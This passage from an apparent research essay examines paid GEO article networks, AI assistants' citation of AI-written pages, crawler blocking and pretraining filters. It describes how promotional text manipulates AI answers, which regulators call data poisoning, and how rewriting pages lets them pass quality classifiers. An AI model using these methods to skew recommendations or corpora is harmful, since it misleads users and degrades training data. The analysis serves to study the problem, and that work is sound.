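*GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a paid GEO network in China. The researchers ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then searched three content platforms for other companies those accounts had promoted, which led them to more accounts. The 1,985 accounts they analysed had published 466,357 articles that appeared to be paid promotion.

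On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the median account in the network had nine followers. Listicles made up 16% of the promotional articles on the network's main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025, while Chinese AI assistants were adding web search.

The researchers then asked nine AI assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the kinds of questions that the articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if it includes copies on other sites and every other page that named a client, but that figure is too high because it also counts genuine coverage.

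In a larger set of questions, answers named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brand in the category 68% of the time. The clients' rate seems high for small brands, but the study doesn't establish that the articles caused it, and clients with more articles didn't appear more often. However, Baidu's assistant repeated one slogan the network had spread, which ranks bicycle brands as "one king and four queens" with a client as king.

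In March 2026 a national consumer-rights broadcast exposed GEO services in China, and regulators later described malicious GEO marketing as AI data poisoning. On the main Bilibili accounts, the share of promotional articles with ranking titles fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% in September 2026, while more titles were phrased as buyers' questions. The number of accounts publishing each month didn't fall after the broadcast.

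The articles could also reach models through training, although the study didn't test this. At 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 470 million tokens, or 1/30,000 the size of FineWeb. Like the posts about eggs, they would matter mainly for narrow subjects, such as an obscure liver supplement.

### What AI answer systems cite

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) checked how often AI answers cite AI-written pages. They asked four systems 712 questions about health, politics and the environment through the ordinary web interfaces. They extracted text from 19,154 of the 26,266 different sources the answers cited. Pangram's detector classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The rate was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT.

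The true share is probably higher. The detector missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as publishing AI text, though people may have written some of those articles. If it also missed 31% of the AI-generated cited sources, about 23% of all cited sources would be AI-generated.

The audit covers only retrieval and doesn't identify who paid for the pages. Some of the flagged text was on government and scientific sites, including the medical archive PubMed Central. Questions about what to buy would probably turn up more marketing text.

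Ordinary display ads also pay for many of the pages that AI answers cite. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery collected 7,583 of the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Just over half of the pages the summaries cited carried visible ads. The sample consisted of trending searches, many of them about sport, so the share may differ for other subjects.

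### Brand preferences learned in training

Models have brand preferences even when they don't search. Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model product descriptions with randomly assigned brand names and told it the names carried no information. The same description reached the top three in 80% of answers under one name and 39% under another.

These preferences also affect retrieval. When ChatGPT's model would recommend a brand from memory, it wrote that brand into its search queries 67% of the time, compared with 11% otherwise. In 46% of the cases where it mentioned a brand the user hadn't named, none of the pages it cited named that brand either.

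Better information can outweigh a familiar brand. *Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found that well-known brands won almost every time when products were otherwise identical, but no longer dominated once the products differed in quality.

Parikh (2026), in *How Language Models Learn Taste*, looked for the stage of training at which models' preferences form. Most of the 102 models he tested answered Nike when asked to name a running-shoe brand, but Brooks when asked to recommend one. The most common answer differed between the two questions in 26 of 42 product categories.

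Some of this preference comes from pretraining. One model that had only been pretrained completed "If you want a good web browser, I recommend" with Firefox in 13 of 20 tries, and "A well-known web browser is" with Chrome in 10 of 20. Reviews, forum posts and affiliate lists on the web could all have contributed, and the test can't separate their effects.

A later training stage, direct preference optimisation, strengthened the preference. In this stage, developers show the model pairs of answers and train it to favour the better one. This made three open models 11 to 24 percentage points more likely to choose the brands that models generally recommend, even though the training pairs hardly mentioned those brands. Parikh suspects that the AI models that judged the answers passed on their own preferences.

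The evidence that marketing text causes these preferences is thin. None of these studies changed the amount of marketing in a pretraining corpus and measured the effect on recommendations. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) compared six models' recommendations with measures of each brand's prominence. Google search interest predicted the recommendations best, and advertising spending added little to the prediction once the other measures were included. Ads may still have an indirect effect by making people search for a brand.

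### Why GEO text can pay without readers

Unlike a display-ad farm, GEO text can make money without human visitors, as long as a crawler collects it and the AI system passes the recommendation on to someone who buys.

Suppose the carpet-cleaner company makes $30 on each machine. At one cent an article, one extra sale pays for 3,000 articles. Earning the same $30 from display ads takes about 1,200 visits at the ANA's 2025 prices, with ten filled ad slots per page. The company doesn't need ads on its articles, and neither do the clinics that publish AI-written posts.

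Affiliate lists are closer to display-ad farms because they depend on website visits for income. If a chatbot repeats a recommendation from a list and the user buys the product directly from the manufacturer, the affiliate gets no commission. As AI answers reduce visits to websites, affiliates lose income, while the manufacturer can still gain from the same text.

Companies have much less reason to target training than retrieval, because the benefit would arrive months later and they couldn't tell which articles had produced it. Most GEO text that reaches a pretraining corpus is therefore probably a by-product of attempts to influence retrieval. Its volume depends on what companies believe will work, and they are buying hundreds of thousands of articles despite weak evidence that it does.

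## Which ad-funded sites let AI crawlers in

A company that publishes articles to get its carpet cleaner mentioned in AI answers wants crawlers to read them. A newspaper that depends on visits has a reason to keep crawlers out, because people are less likely to open an article if a chatbot can tell them what it says. Either owner can set the rule in robots.txt for free. If the sites that spend the most on their text block AI crawlers and the cheapest sites don't, training data will get worse even if the web stays the same. Statisticians call this a selection effect, where the sample changes because some kinds of site are more likely than others to drop out.

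### Large sites have more ads and more blocks

Longpre and colleagues recorded ads and crawler rules for the same sites in 2024, when blocking was new. They found ads on 53.2% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most text, and on 5.4% of domains picked at random. They used the random sample to represent the millions of uninspected sites and estimated how much of each corpus came from sites with ads.

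| Corpus | Share of tokens from sites with ads | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 23.5% | 11% to 36% |
| RefinedWeb | 44.8% | 10% to 79% |
| Dolma | 34.8% | 17% to 53% |

The intervals are wide because only about 108 of the 2,000 random sites had ads, so a few unusually large ones can change the result a lot. Even at the low ends, at least a tenth of the text came from sites with ads.

The large sites also blocked AI crawlers more often. About 26.5% of them shut out at least one completely, compared with 3.4% of the random sites, and the share rose to 38.4% among the top 100. The comparison is between large and random sites, so it doesn't show that ads lead to blocking. Half of the large sites published news, compared with 5.3% of the random ones, and news publishers tend to run ads and to worry about AI.

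In August 2023, when OpenAI announced that its crawler, GPTBot, would obey robots.txt, about 1% of the tokens in the three corpora came from sites that fully blocked an AI crawler. By April 2024, that share had risen to between 5% and 7%. Among the largest sites, it rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% over the same period.

### What AI answers do to visits and ad income

The best evidence that AI answers reduce visits to publishers' sites comes from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) paid 1,065 Americans to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension hid every Overview and moved the other results up for one group, and changed nothing for another.

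Google produced an Overview for about 42% of searches. On these searches, people who saw the Overview clicked on an average of 0.38 ordinary results, compared with 0.61 for people who didn't see it. In a later account of the experiment, Agarwal and Sen put the loss at 39.8%. If these searches would otherwise lead to as many clicks as other searches, publishers lose about 17% of their clicks from Google overall. Clicks on Google's own search ads didn't change, and people without Overviews were just as happy with their searches. The participants all used Chrome on a desktop computer, so the effect on phones could be different.

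The links inside an Overview do little to make up for this. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed 900 US adults for a month and found that they clicked a cited source in only about 1% of visits to an Overview.

How-to pages are especially exposed to competition from Google's AI Overviews. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found that, in a sample of trending searches, 64.7% of those phrased as questions produced an Overview, compared with 9.5% of the others. Someone who asks Google how to get coffee out of a carpet will probably see an AI answer before any link to a how-to page.

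The same loss matters much more to a publisher whose pages are expensive to produce. Suppose the local paper's $300 council story gets 12,000 visits, just enough to cover its cost. If all those readers came through searches with an Overview, a 39.8% loss would leave about 7,200 visits and $184 in income. An article that cost one cent to produce and fell from ten visits to six would still earn 15 times its cost.

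Actual traffic figures are worse for news sites but harder to interpret. Visits to top US news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to data in Flynn and Fischer (2026), *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, though the starting month included a presidential election. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the UK's competition regulator that click-through rates had fallen by as much as 89% in 2025, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*. The 89% figure is presumably the company's worst case, and the company wants the regulator to act against Google.

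AI isn't the only cause of news publishers' falling traffic. *Habitual Publisher Traffic Is Collapsing* (Clarkson-Bennett, 2026) argues that fewer people were going directly to news sites well before AI answers arrived, and that publishers' problems lie partly with their audiences. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) supports the timing with data on 30 newspaper sites. It found that direct visits were already falling before Google launched AI Overviews in May 2024, while visits from search held steady until then, and that both fell afterwards.

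It is less clear that ad income has fallen too. Thirteen British publishers reported 4.55% less digital revenue in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but 5.06% more income from display ads, probably because they sold more ads directly to advertisers at higher prices (Tobitt, 2026, *'First tremors' of AI earthquake showing in digital revenue hit*). Small sites seldom have a sales team that can do this. The music site Stereogum blamed Overviews for the loss of 70% of its ad revenue, and the travel blog The Planet D closed after losing 90% of its traffic.

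### Blocking doesn't bring the visits back

A newspaper can't stop these losses by blocking GPTBot, because Google builds Overviews from the pages in its search index. If it blocks Google's search crawler instead, it gives up its search traffic. The UK regulator has proposed giving publishers more control over whether Google uses their pages in Overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would restore many visits, since Google could still show an Overview written from other sites' pages.

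Publishers that block chatbot companies' crawlers may lose visits. Zhao and Berman compared publishers' traffic before and after the publishers first blocked an AI crawler with the traffic of publishers that hadn't blocked one. Weekly visits fell by about 7% within six weeks of the block. Zhao and Berman suggest that chatbots mentioned publishers that had blocked crawlers less often, so fewer people thought of visiting them.

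That explanation doesn't easily fit the speed of the fall. A model doesn't lose what it learned from a newspaper within six weeks of its crawler's last visit, and few people found news through chatbots before May 2024. The study had only 24 blocking publishers in its main sample, and the interval runs from a loss of about 1% to about 13%. The effect was no longer statistically significant after about 20 weeks, and the study found no sign of it among smaller publishers. A modest short-term loss is plausible, but I wouldn't rely much on the 7% figure.

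Newspapers have also tried to earn more from the visitors they still get. The number of advertising and tracking components on their pages rose by 50.1% relative to retail sites. They responded to a lower *V* in the profit formula by raising *a*, the number of ads each visitor loads.

### Reputable news sites block the most

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that by September 2025, 10.6% of the million most visited websites blocked GPTBot and 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot. The share blocking GPTBot was 25.2% among the top thousand sites, over 14% among news and politics sites, and 4.0% among shopping sites.

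News sites rated as more accurate are far more likely to block GPTBot. The study matched 3,668 news outlets with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades outlets on accuracy and political leaning. Of the outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used the same ratings to compare 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, looking for rules against any of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The reputable sites named 15.5 AI crawlers on average, while the misinformation sites named fewer than one.

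Companies that want customers to find them block AI crawlers about as rarely as the misinformation sites do. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) checked 569 startups' websites, and only 18 blocked a crawler that collects training data.

| Sites | Crawlers checked | Share that block |
|---|---|---|
| News outlets rated high for accuracy | GPTBot | 55.4% |
| News outlets rated mixed | GPTBot | 8.4% |
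| News outlets rated low | GPTBot | 3.7% |
| Reputable news sites with a robots.txt file | any of 63 | 60.0% |
| Misinformation sites with a robots.txt file | any of 63 | 9.1% |
| Startups' websites | any of seven | 3.2% |

The gap between reputable and misinformation sites in blocking AI crawlers has grown. In September 2023, 23% of the reputable sites and 4.6% of the misinformation sites blocked an AI crawler. By May 2025, almost 60% of the reputable sites and about 9% of the misinformation sites did.

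The two news studies agree closely, but they share a rating service, so any bias in its ratings affects both. They also measure accuracy, and neither sorted sites by how they earn money. Some misinformation sites rely on ads, others on donations or political backers, and a site with 26,000 posts about eggs might never be rated. Content farms probably rarely block crawlers, but nobody has published a count.

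### How much blocking changes a corpus

The effect on a corpus depends on how much the blocking rates differ. If a share *p* of the text comes from reputable sites, a fraction *b* of which block the crawler, and a fraction *d* of the other sites also block it, then

Reputable share after blocking = *p* × (1 − *b*) / (*p* × (1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*))

In May 2025, 48.3% of the reputable news sites and 3.1% of the misinformation sites blocked CCBot. If the two groups published equal amounts of text and every site that blocked CCBot dropped out, the reputable sites' share of the text would fall from 50% to about 35%.

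The change is much smaller for the web as a whole, where few sites of any kind block crawlers. Suppose AI wrote 30% of all pages, and sites blocked the crawler from 10% of human-written pages but only 2% of AI-written ones. The AI share of the crawl would then be about 32%. At the growth rate Visokay's group measured, AI text would gain those two points in under three months even without blocking. Blocking could therefore badly damage the news in a corpus while barely affecting its advice on removing stains.

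Real corpora have changed in the expected direction. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that outlets rated highly for accuracy supplied 0.46% of the tokens in FineWeb's text from 2020 and 0.26% in 2025. In a slice of 170 billion tokens, that is a fall from about 780 million to 440 million. Blocking is an obvious possible cause, but the study didn't isolate its effect. Publishers may have put more articles behind paywalls, for instance, or Common Crawl may have sampled different pages.

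One measure of quality rose, however. The researchers took 10,000 passages from each FineWeb release since 2015 and scored them with the classifier that Hugging Face uses to pick out educational text. The share of tokens that passed went from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

This is good evidence against a general collapse in quality, but weak evidence about the effects of blocking. The study splits its data at 2022, more than a year before sites began to block GPTBot, so the rise could have come before the blocking. The classifier also scores text by how useful it would be for teaching, so an accurate news report of a council meeting might score poorly. AI-written explainers may score well, which would raise the average as they spread, but the study didn't test this.

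Blocking also has less effect on old text. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that CCBot collected before 2024 came from pages it may no longer fetch, judging by sites' rules in August 2025. Those pages are still in the archive, and developers who pool many years of crawls still use them. Blocking instead keeps out newer reporting, and the newer crawls also contain the most AI-written text. A model trained this way might learn about 2019 politics from newspapers but about 2026 politics partly from sites that rewrite newspaper stories.

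### Why cheap sites might leave crawlers alone

One explanation is that a publisher who paid a cent for an article has almost nothing to lose if AI systems reduce visits to it. An arbitrage site has even less reason to block crawlers because it buys its visitors.

Some site owners want AI systems to read their text. Sellers of carpet cleaners do, and so do propagandists, who gain if a chatbot repeats a false story without naming its source. This would fit the low rates of blocking among startups and misinformation sites, although it's unclear from the startups' rules alone whether the owners chose to allow crawlers.

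Neglect could also explain much of the gap. More than a quarter of the working misinformation sites had no valid robots.txt file, compared with under 4% of the reputable sites, and crawlers may treat a missing file as permission. Somebody who runs 200 sites from one template may never have thought about the file, while a newspaper is more likely to have lawyers and engineers who follow AI news. Popularity doesn't seem to account for the whole gap, since ten of the 14 most popular misinformation sites that Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues could check set no limits on AI crawlers.

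A large publisher may also block crawlers to bargain. It can hardly charge an AI company for articles that the company's crawler collects free.

Nobody has tested these explanations against each other. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues list a site's size, how it makes money and the value of its content as possible causes, and leave them for later work. A fair test would compare ad-funded sites of similar size that spend very different amounts on their text. Longpre's group recorded both ads and crawler rules on the same sites, so their data would be a good place to start.

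### When a block doesn't keep text out

A robots.txt file is a request, which the main crawlers seem to honour. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two studies which found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl followed sites' rules. In June 2024, the AI search company Perplexity was accused in news reports of crawling sites against their rules. The next month, 26 reputable news sites that had given its crawler partial access barred it completely.

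Some owners also let AI crawlers in by mistake. In 2024, 4.5% of the sites that Longpre and colleagues checked blocked crawler names that Anthropic doesn't recognise but not its real crawler, ClaudeBot. Many publishers object only in their terms of service, which most crawlers don't follow. Sites whose terms restrict crawling supplied about 45% of C4's tokens, while sites that blocked AI crawlers in robots.txt supplied about 5%.

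A publisher can block an AI company's crawler for training data but allow the one that fetches pages for chatbot users. If the company later trains on its users' conversations, text from those pages could end up in the training data. A crawl can also pick up a blocked article from sites that copy or rewrite it.

Several newspapers with OpenAI licensing deals, including the *Washington Post* and *The Times*, have allowed its crawlers while blocking others, so OpenAI can train on reporting that is missing from recent Common Crawl releases. The selection effect is therefore probably worse in open corpora than in the richest companies' private ones, though nobody outside those companies can check. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to get most of the deals, because small ones have little bargaining power.

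Cloudflare, which carries and protects the traffic of millions of websites, can refuse AI crawlers at its servers regardless of a site's robots.txt file, and it made blocking them the default for new sites in July 2025. It also offers to manage the file for owners and has introduced "Content-Signal" lines, which state whether a site's text may be used for search, for AI answers or for training. Uptake in the files is low so far. In *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 26 of the 569 startups' sites had a Content-Signal line, and one had a section managed by Cloudflare. These files don't show how many sites refuse crawlers at the network level.

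Default blocking could shrink the selection effect, because it applies to content farms as much as to newspapers. Slight evidence for this predates Cloudflare's change to its default. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under ClaudeBot's name, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. But when they used another crawler name, Anthropic-AI, 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites refused.

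The misinformation sites' refusals look less deliberate than those of the reputable sites. Of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both crawler names, only one also asked both to stay out in robots.txt, compared with 230 of the 486 reputable sites that refused both. The refusals at the other 55 may come from settings chosen by hosting companies or built into security software, though the study didn't check. An owner who wants to appear in AI answers can still turn such a setting off.

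## Whether data pipelines can remove content farms

Even if a content farm lets every crawler in, its pages must still pass the filters that developers apply before training. Penedo and colleagues described FineWeb's filters in detail and published the code, so anyone can work out how the filters would treat a particular article.

Suppose a content farm replaces a freelancer's page about cleaning carpets with one written by a language model. The new page has a thousand words in 20 paragraphs under eight headings, surrounded by ten ads. It gives the same advice as a hundred other sites, but in new sentences and with perfect grammar. Nobody has checked whether the mixture of vinegar and washing-up liquid it recommends is safe for wool.

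### One article in FineWeb's pipeline

| Step | What the step removes | Does the article survive? |
|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | menus, footers and ads around the main text | yes, without its ads |
| URL blocklist | adult sites | yes |
| Language check | pages that score below 0.65 for English | yes |
| MassiveText rules | pages with too few words, few common words or a lot of repetition | yes |
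| Deduplication | pages that largely match another page in the same crawl | yes, unless it is a near copy |
| C4 rules | very short pages, placeholder text, pages with curly brackets | yes |
| FineWeb's own rules | pages made up largely of short, repeated or unpunctuated lines | yes |
| FineWeb-Edu classifier | pages that score below 3 out of 5 for educational value | probably not |

The last step is optional. It produces a smaller corpus, FineWeb-Edu, and developers who train on plain FineWeb skip it.

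The extraction program, Trafilatura, works on the page's raw code. Common Crawl also supplies plain text, but it contains so much menu text that a small model trained on it scored worse. After extraction, the carpet article is 28 lines long, and nothing in them shows that the page had ads.

DeepMind wrote the MassiveText rules for the corpus behind its Gopher model. The rules remove pages that aren't really prose, such as lists of keywords, but an article written by a language model easily passes them.

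Deduplication is the step most likely to hurt a content farm, since farms often copy. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into all its runs of five consecutive words. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in the two pages together. Comparing billions of pages directly would take too long, so the program reduces each page to 112 numbers, chosen so that two pages agree on any one of them with probability *s*. It sorts the numbers into 14 groups of eight and treats two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in any group. The chance of this is

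Chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

| Similarity of the two pages | Chance that the program matches them |
|---|---|
| 90% | over 99.9% |
| 75% | 77% |
| 50% | 5% |
| 33% | 0.2% |

Changing every tenth word of an article changes half of its five-word sequences. Only a third of all the sequences in the old and new versions then appear in both, so a deduplication program that compares these sequences almost never matches the two directly. When a language model writes about the same stain for two different sites, the articles usually differ in far more than one word in ten.

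The program keeps one randomly chosen page from each group of duplicates, so when a farm copies a newspaper story word for word, the farm's copy may be the one that stays. FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each crawl, because Penedo's team found that removing them across all crawls improved models little. A farm article that stays online can therefore enter the corpus again with each crawl that collects it.

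FineWeb's own rules filter pages by the shape of their text. They discard a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation, if at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters, or if repeated lines contain at least 10% of its characters. The carpet article passes the first two rules because 20 of its 28 lines (71%) end in a full stop and only its eight headings (29%) are short.

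Slideshows on arbitrage sites, which buy their visitors, are probably easier to filter out than search-farm pages. If each slide has its own address and only 60 words of text, rules against very short pages may remove it. However, search-farm pages are more likely to be in the crawl.

### What the rules catch

Penedo's team found their rules by comparing the junk-filled remainder of the 2013 crawl with a better version of the same crawl. They collected over 50 statistics on each, picked out those that differed most, and tested 16 candidate rules by training small models on the filtered text. The three rules they kept removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average test score by about 1%. These rules may miss newer content farms, though, because the junk dates from before anyone could buy a thousand clean words for a cent.

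*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of tools for obstructing AI crawlers, gives some idea of how such rules treat newer kinds of junk text. The researchers rebuilt the pipelines of FineWeb, C4 and DCLM (a corpus by a large academic and industry group) and ran several kinds of text through each.

| Text | Passes FineWeb | Passes C4 | Passes DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl pages, 28% of them in English | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
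| Pages already in FineWeb | 84.8% | 79.6% | 1.2% |
| Real technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |
| Fluent machine-generated text, most of it with errors | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Nonsense in a tidy page layout | 91.9% | 49.2% | 0.0% |

The nonsense text came from a program that picks each word by looking only at the few before it, so a sentence makes sense for only a few words at a time. FineWeb's rules let through almost all of it. Removing the punctuation from the ends of the lines cut the pass rate to 16.4%, so the rules evidently depended far more on punctuation than on meaning.

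The fluent generated text came from a service that feeds deliberately faulty pages to AI crawlers. Human checkers found mistakes, such as broken logic or invented facts, in about 70% of a sample. FineWeb's rules removed most of this text, but not because of its mistakes. The text resembled technical documentation, which has many symbols, and one of the MassiveText rules requires most words to contain a letter. The same rule removed real documentation even more often. An article about carpets has few symbols, so it would probably pass about as often as ordinary pages in FineWeb do.

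The DCLM column is weak evidence about generated text, because the rebuilt pipeline rejected almost everything, including 98.8% of the pages already in FineWeb. Also, none of these samples came from ad-funded sites. But the AI-dominant sites that He and Govindan found had all passed a loosened version of Dolma's quality rules, which also suggests that ordinary AI articles get through.

### How a quality classifier learns

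Rules can't detect an article that is well formed but has no substance, so many developers add a quality classifier, a small model that scores each page.

To build the FineWeb-Edu classifier, Penedo's team asked a large language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, to rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. Rating every page in FineWeb this way would have cost too much, so they used 410,000 of the ratings to train a much smaller model to imitate the large one, and checked it on the other 50,000. The small model turns a page into a list of numbers that represent its meaning, then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to get the score. It reads at most the first 512 tokens of a page, or roughly 400 words.

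The program rounds the score to a whole number and keeps the page if the result is at least 3. About 9% of FineWeb's tokens pass. A small model trained on them scored 37% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 33% for a model trained on plain FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46% to 57%.

*Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz, 2026) reprints the rating instructions. A page earns its first point for basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements. The third point requires "key concepts relevant to school curricula". The carpet article would probably get one or two points and be filtered out.

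The classifier used to build FineWeb-Edu filters mostly by subject. It would reject an excellent guide to carpet stains by a textile chemist, but it might well accept an ad-filled content farm's AI-written article on why volcanoes erupt. FineWeb-Edu has a larger share of pages on education and history than FineWeb, and a smaller share on business, entertainment and travel. Cutting back those subjects probably removes many ad-funded pages, along with a lot of decent ones.

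The subjects a quality filter favors also depend on how its classifier was built. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering*, Negoiță, Masala and Rebedea (2025) applied the FineWeb-Edu method to Romanian, using a different model to rate the text. Pages about food made up a similar share of the English and Romanian text before filtering, but the Romanian filter raised that share and the English one lowered it. A content farm that publishes recipes would therefore do better under the Romanian filter.

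Other developers have tried rating the writing instead. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPERON*, had a language model label 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high quality, based on accuracy, clarity, coherence, grammar, depth and usefulness. A classifier trained on these labels put 1.9 trillion of the 4.7 trillion English tokens in the top group. The carpet article would score well on grammar and clarity, but the labelling model had only the text, so it couldn't test the vinegar mixture on wool.

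The resulting models did worse than competing models on standard tests, but a language model that compared the outputs rated their prose higher. A language model had also labelled the training text, so this rating may partly reflect a bias that the two models share.

These classifiers remove some empty pages. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), researchers read the 25 samples that each of several classifiers ranked lowest and found poorly written or uninformative text. But a competent, unnecessary article about coffee stains probably ranks somewhere in the middle.

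### Do the classifiers favour AI-like prose?

The worry is strongest for DCLM. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) trained the pipeline's classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of ordinary web pages. The classifier learns which words and pairs of words are more common in the good half, and the pipeline then keeps the 10% of pages that most resemble that half.

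The good examples were popular answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and text from OpenHermes 2.5, which *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes as a synthetic collection of instructions and answers for training assistants. The ordinary web pages all dated from before 2023, so people wrote nearly all of them. Someone could train a crude AI-text detector on much the same data, with AI answers on one side and human web pages on the other, and DCLM keeps the pages that such a detector would flag.

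Li's team had a good reason to choose text this way. A model trained on it averaged 41.0 across 22 tests, on a scale where 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The average was 35.7 when the team used Wikipedia as the good examples, and 37.5 when it used a mixture of sources like the one OpenAI used for GPT-3.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* offers the most direct evidence on this worry, testing DCLM's classifier without the other pipeline steps. The classifier passed 42.6% of the machine-generated text and 11.2% of real English pages from the raw crawl. It may have responded to explanatory style rather than machine authorship, because the generated text was mostly written as technical documentation, while the real pages were a random mixture that included a lot of rubbish. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave the generated text and the pages in FineWeb similar average scores, 1.21 and 1.14.

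Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had a language model, Qwen 2.5 72B, rewrite 100,000 random FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia. They told it to keep every fact, add none, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and two similar ones from Nvidia.

| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Rejected pages that passed after rewriting |
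|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| Nvidia, trained on Mixtral's ratings | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| Nvidia, trained on Nemotron's ratings | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract gives about 7% for FineWeb-Edu. Either figure is large for a filter that normally keeps about 9% of the text. If every page on the web were rewritten in an encyclopaedic style, FineWeb-Edu would grow by more than half without gaining any new information.

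One of the pages was a customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea. The original scored 0.52. The rewritten version, which refers to the reviewer as "a user" and has a heading about preparing a notable cup of tea, scored 2.76. That rounds up to 3, so the review would now count as educational.

The classifiers' errors come partly from the ratings they learned from. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had three students rate each of 100 documents, using the same instructions as Llama 3.1 70B. The students' scores were 0.77 points lower on average than the model's. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, since the researchers picked documents whose scores had changed a lot after rewriting.

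The experiment can't distinguish between a preference for Wikipedia's style and a preference for AI writing, because a language model did all the rewriting. The difference may not matter much for content farms. Chatbots tend to write articles with headings, definitions and an impersonal tone without being told to, so a farm benefits even though its owner has probably never heard of FineWeb-Edu.

Perplexity filters have a similar problem. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and CC-100 and RedPajama were filtered to keep pages with low perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia. The generated text in *Anti-AI in the Wild* had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for real pages from FineWeb, so a perplexity filter would rank the faulty text above the real pages.

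I think these classifiers do favour the way chatbots write, but the size of the effect is uncertain. He and Govindan already have human-written websites and AI-written versions of the same pages. Running both sets through DCLM's classifier would be a better test, because it would show how much of an advantage the AI versions get when the subject is the same.

### Removing bad lines from good pages

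A pipeline can remove individual lines from a page and keep the rest. Henriksson, Tarkka and Ginter (2025) tried this in *FinerWeb-10BT*. They gave GPT-4o mini 20,000 documents from FineWeb and asked it to mark each line as clean or say what was wrong with it, then merged its hundreds of labels into nine categories. Of the 328,472 lines, 86.2% were clean. Promotional text and spam made up 2.2%, less than formatting problems and other errors (4.0%) or bibliographic references (2.7%).

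The researchers trained a small classifier on the labels and used it to remove either the worst 8% or the worst 25% of lines from ten billion tokens of text. They then trained small GPT-2 models on what remained. With either version, the models needed about a third less training to match the best score of the model trained on unfiltered text on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages. The evidence is limited to one benchmark and a model with only 124 million parameters, and the researchers didn't compare their method with removing lines at random.

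This kind of filter catches copyright notices, tags and press-release headers, so it would clean up the carpet article without removing it. One of the highest-scoring lines in the sample, at 0.966, is an invitation to visit and leave impressions, and another is praise for a shirt. A sentence that recommends a carpet cleaner would probably score just as well, because nothing is wrong with it as a sentence.

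### AI-text detectors as filters

If quality filters can't remove AI articles, developers could use an AI-text detector. Researchers who use a detector to estimate the AI share of the web can correct their total for the expected number of mistakes, but a filter acts on each page separately, so every mistake either deletes a human page or keeps an AI one.

The table uses figures that Visokay and colleagues published to estimate what would happen if a developer applied Open Pangram, the better of their two free detectors, to the August 2026 crawl. It assumes that the detector catches 72% of AI pages, as it did in the standard English test, and wrongly flags human pages as often as it did before 2022.

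| Pages | AI share before filtering | AI share after filtering | Removed pages that people wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 32.8% | 12.5% | 11% |
| English and another language | 20.2% | 9.0% | 61% |

The filter looks worthwhile on English-only pages, but on mixed pages it would delete more human writing than AI writing, because the detector makes far more false positives there. The detector caught only 36.3% of AI texts in languages other than English. That figure is uncertain because more than half of the non-English pages were in languages that none of the test sets covered.

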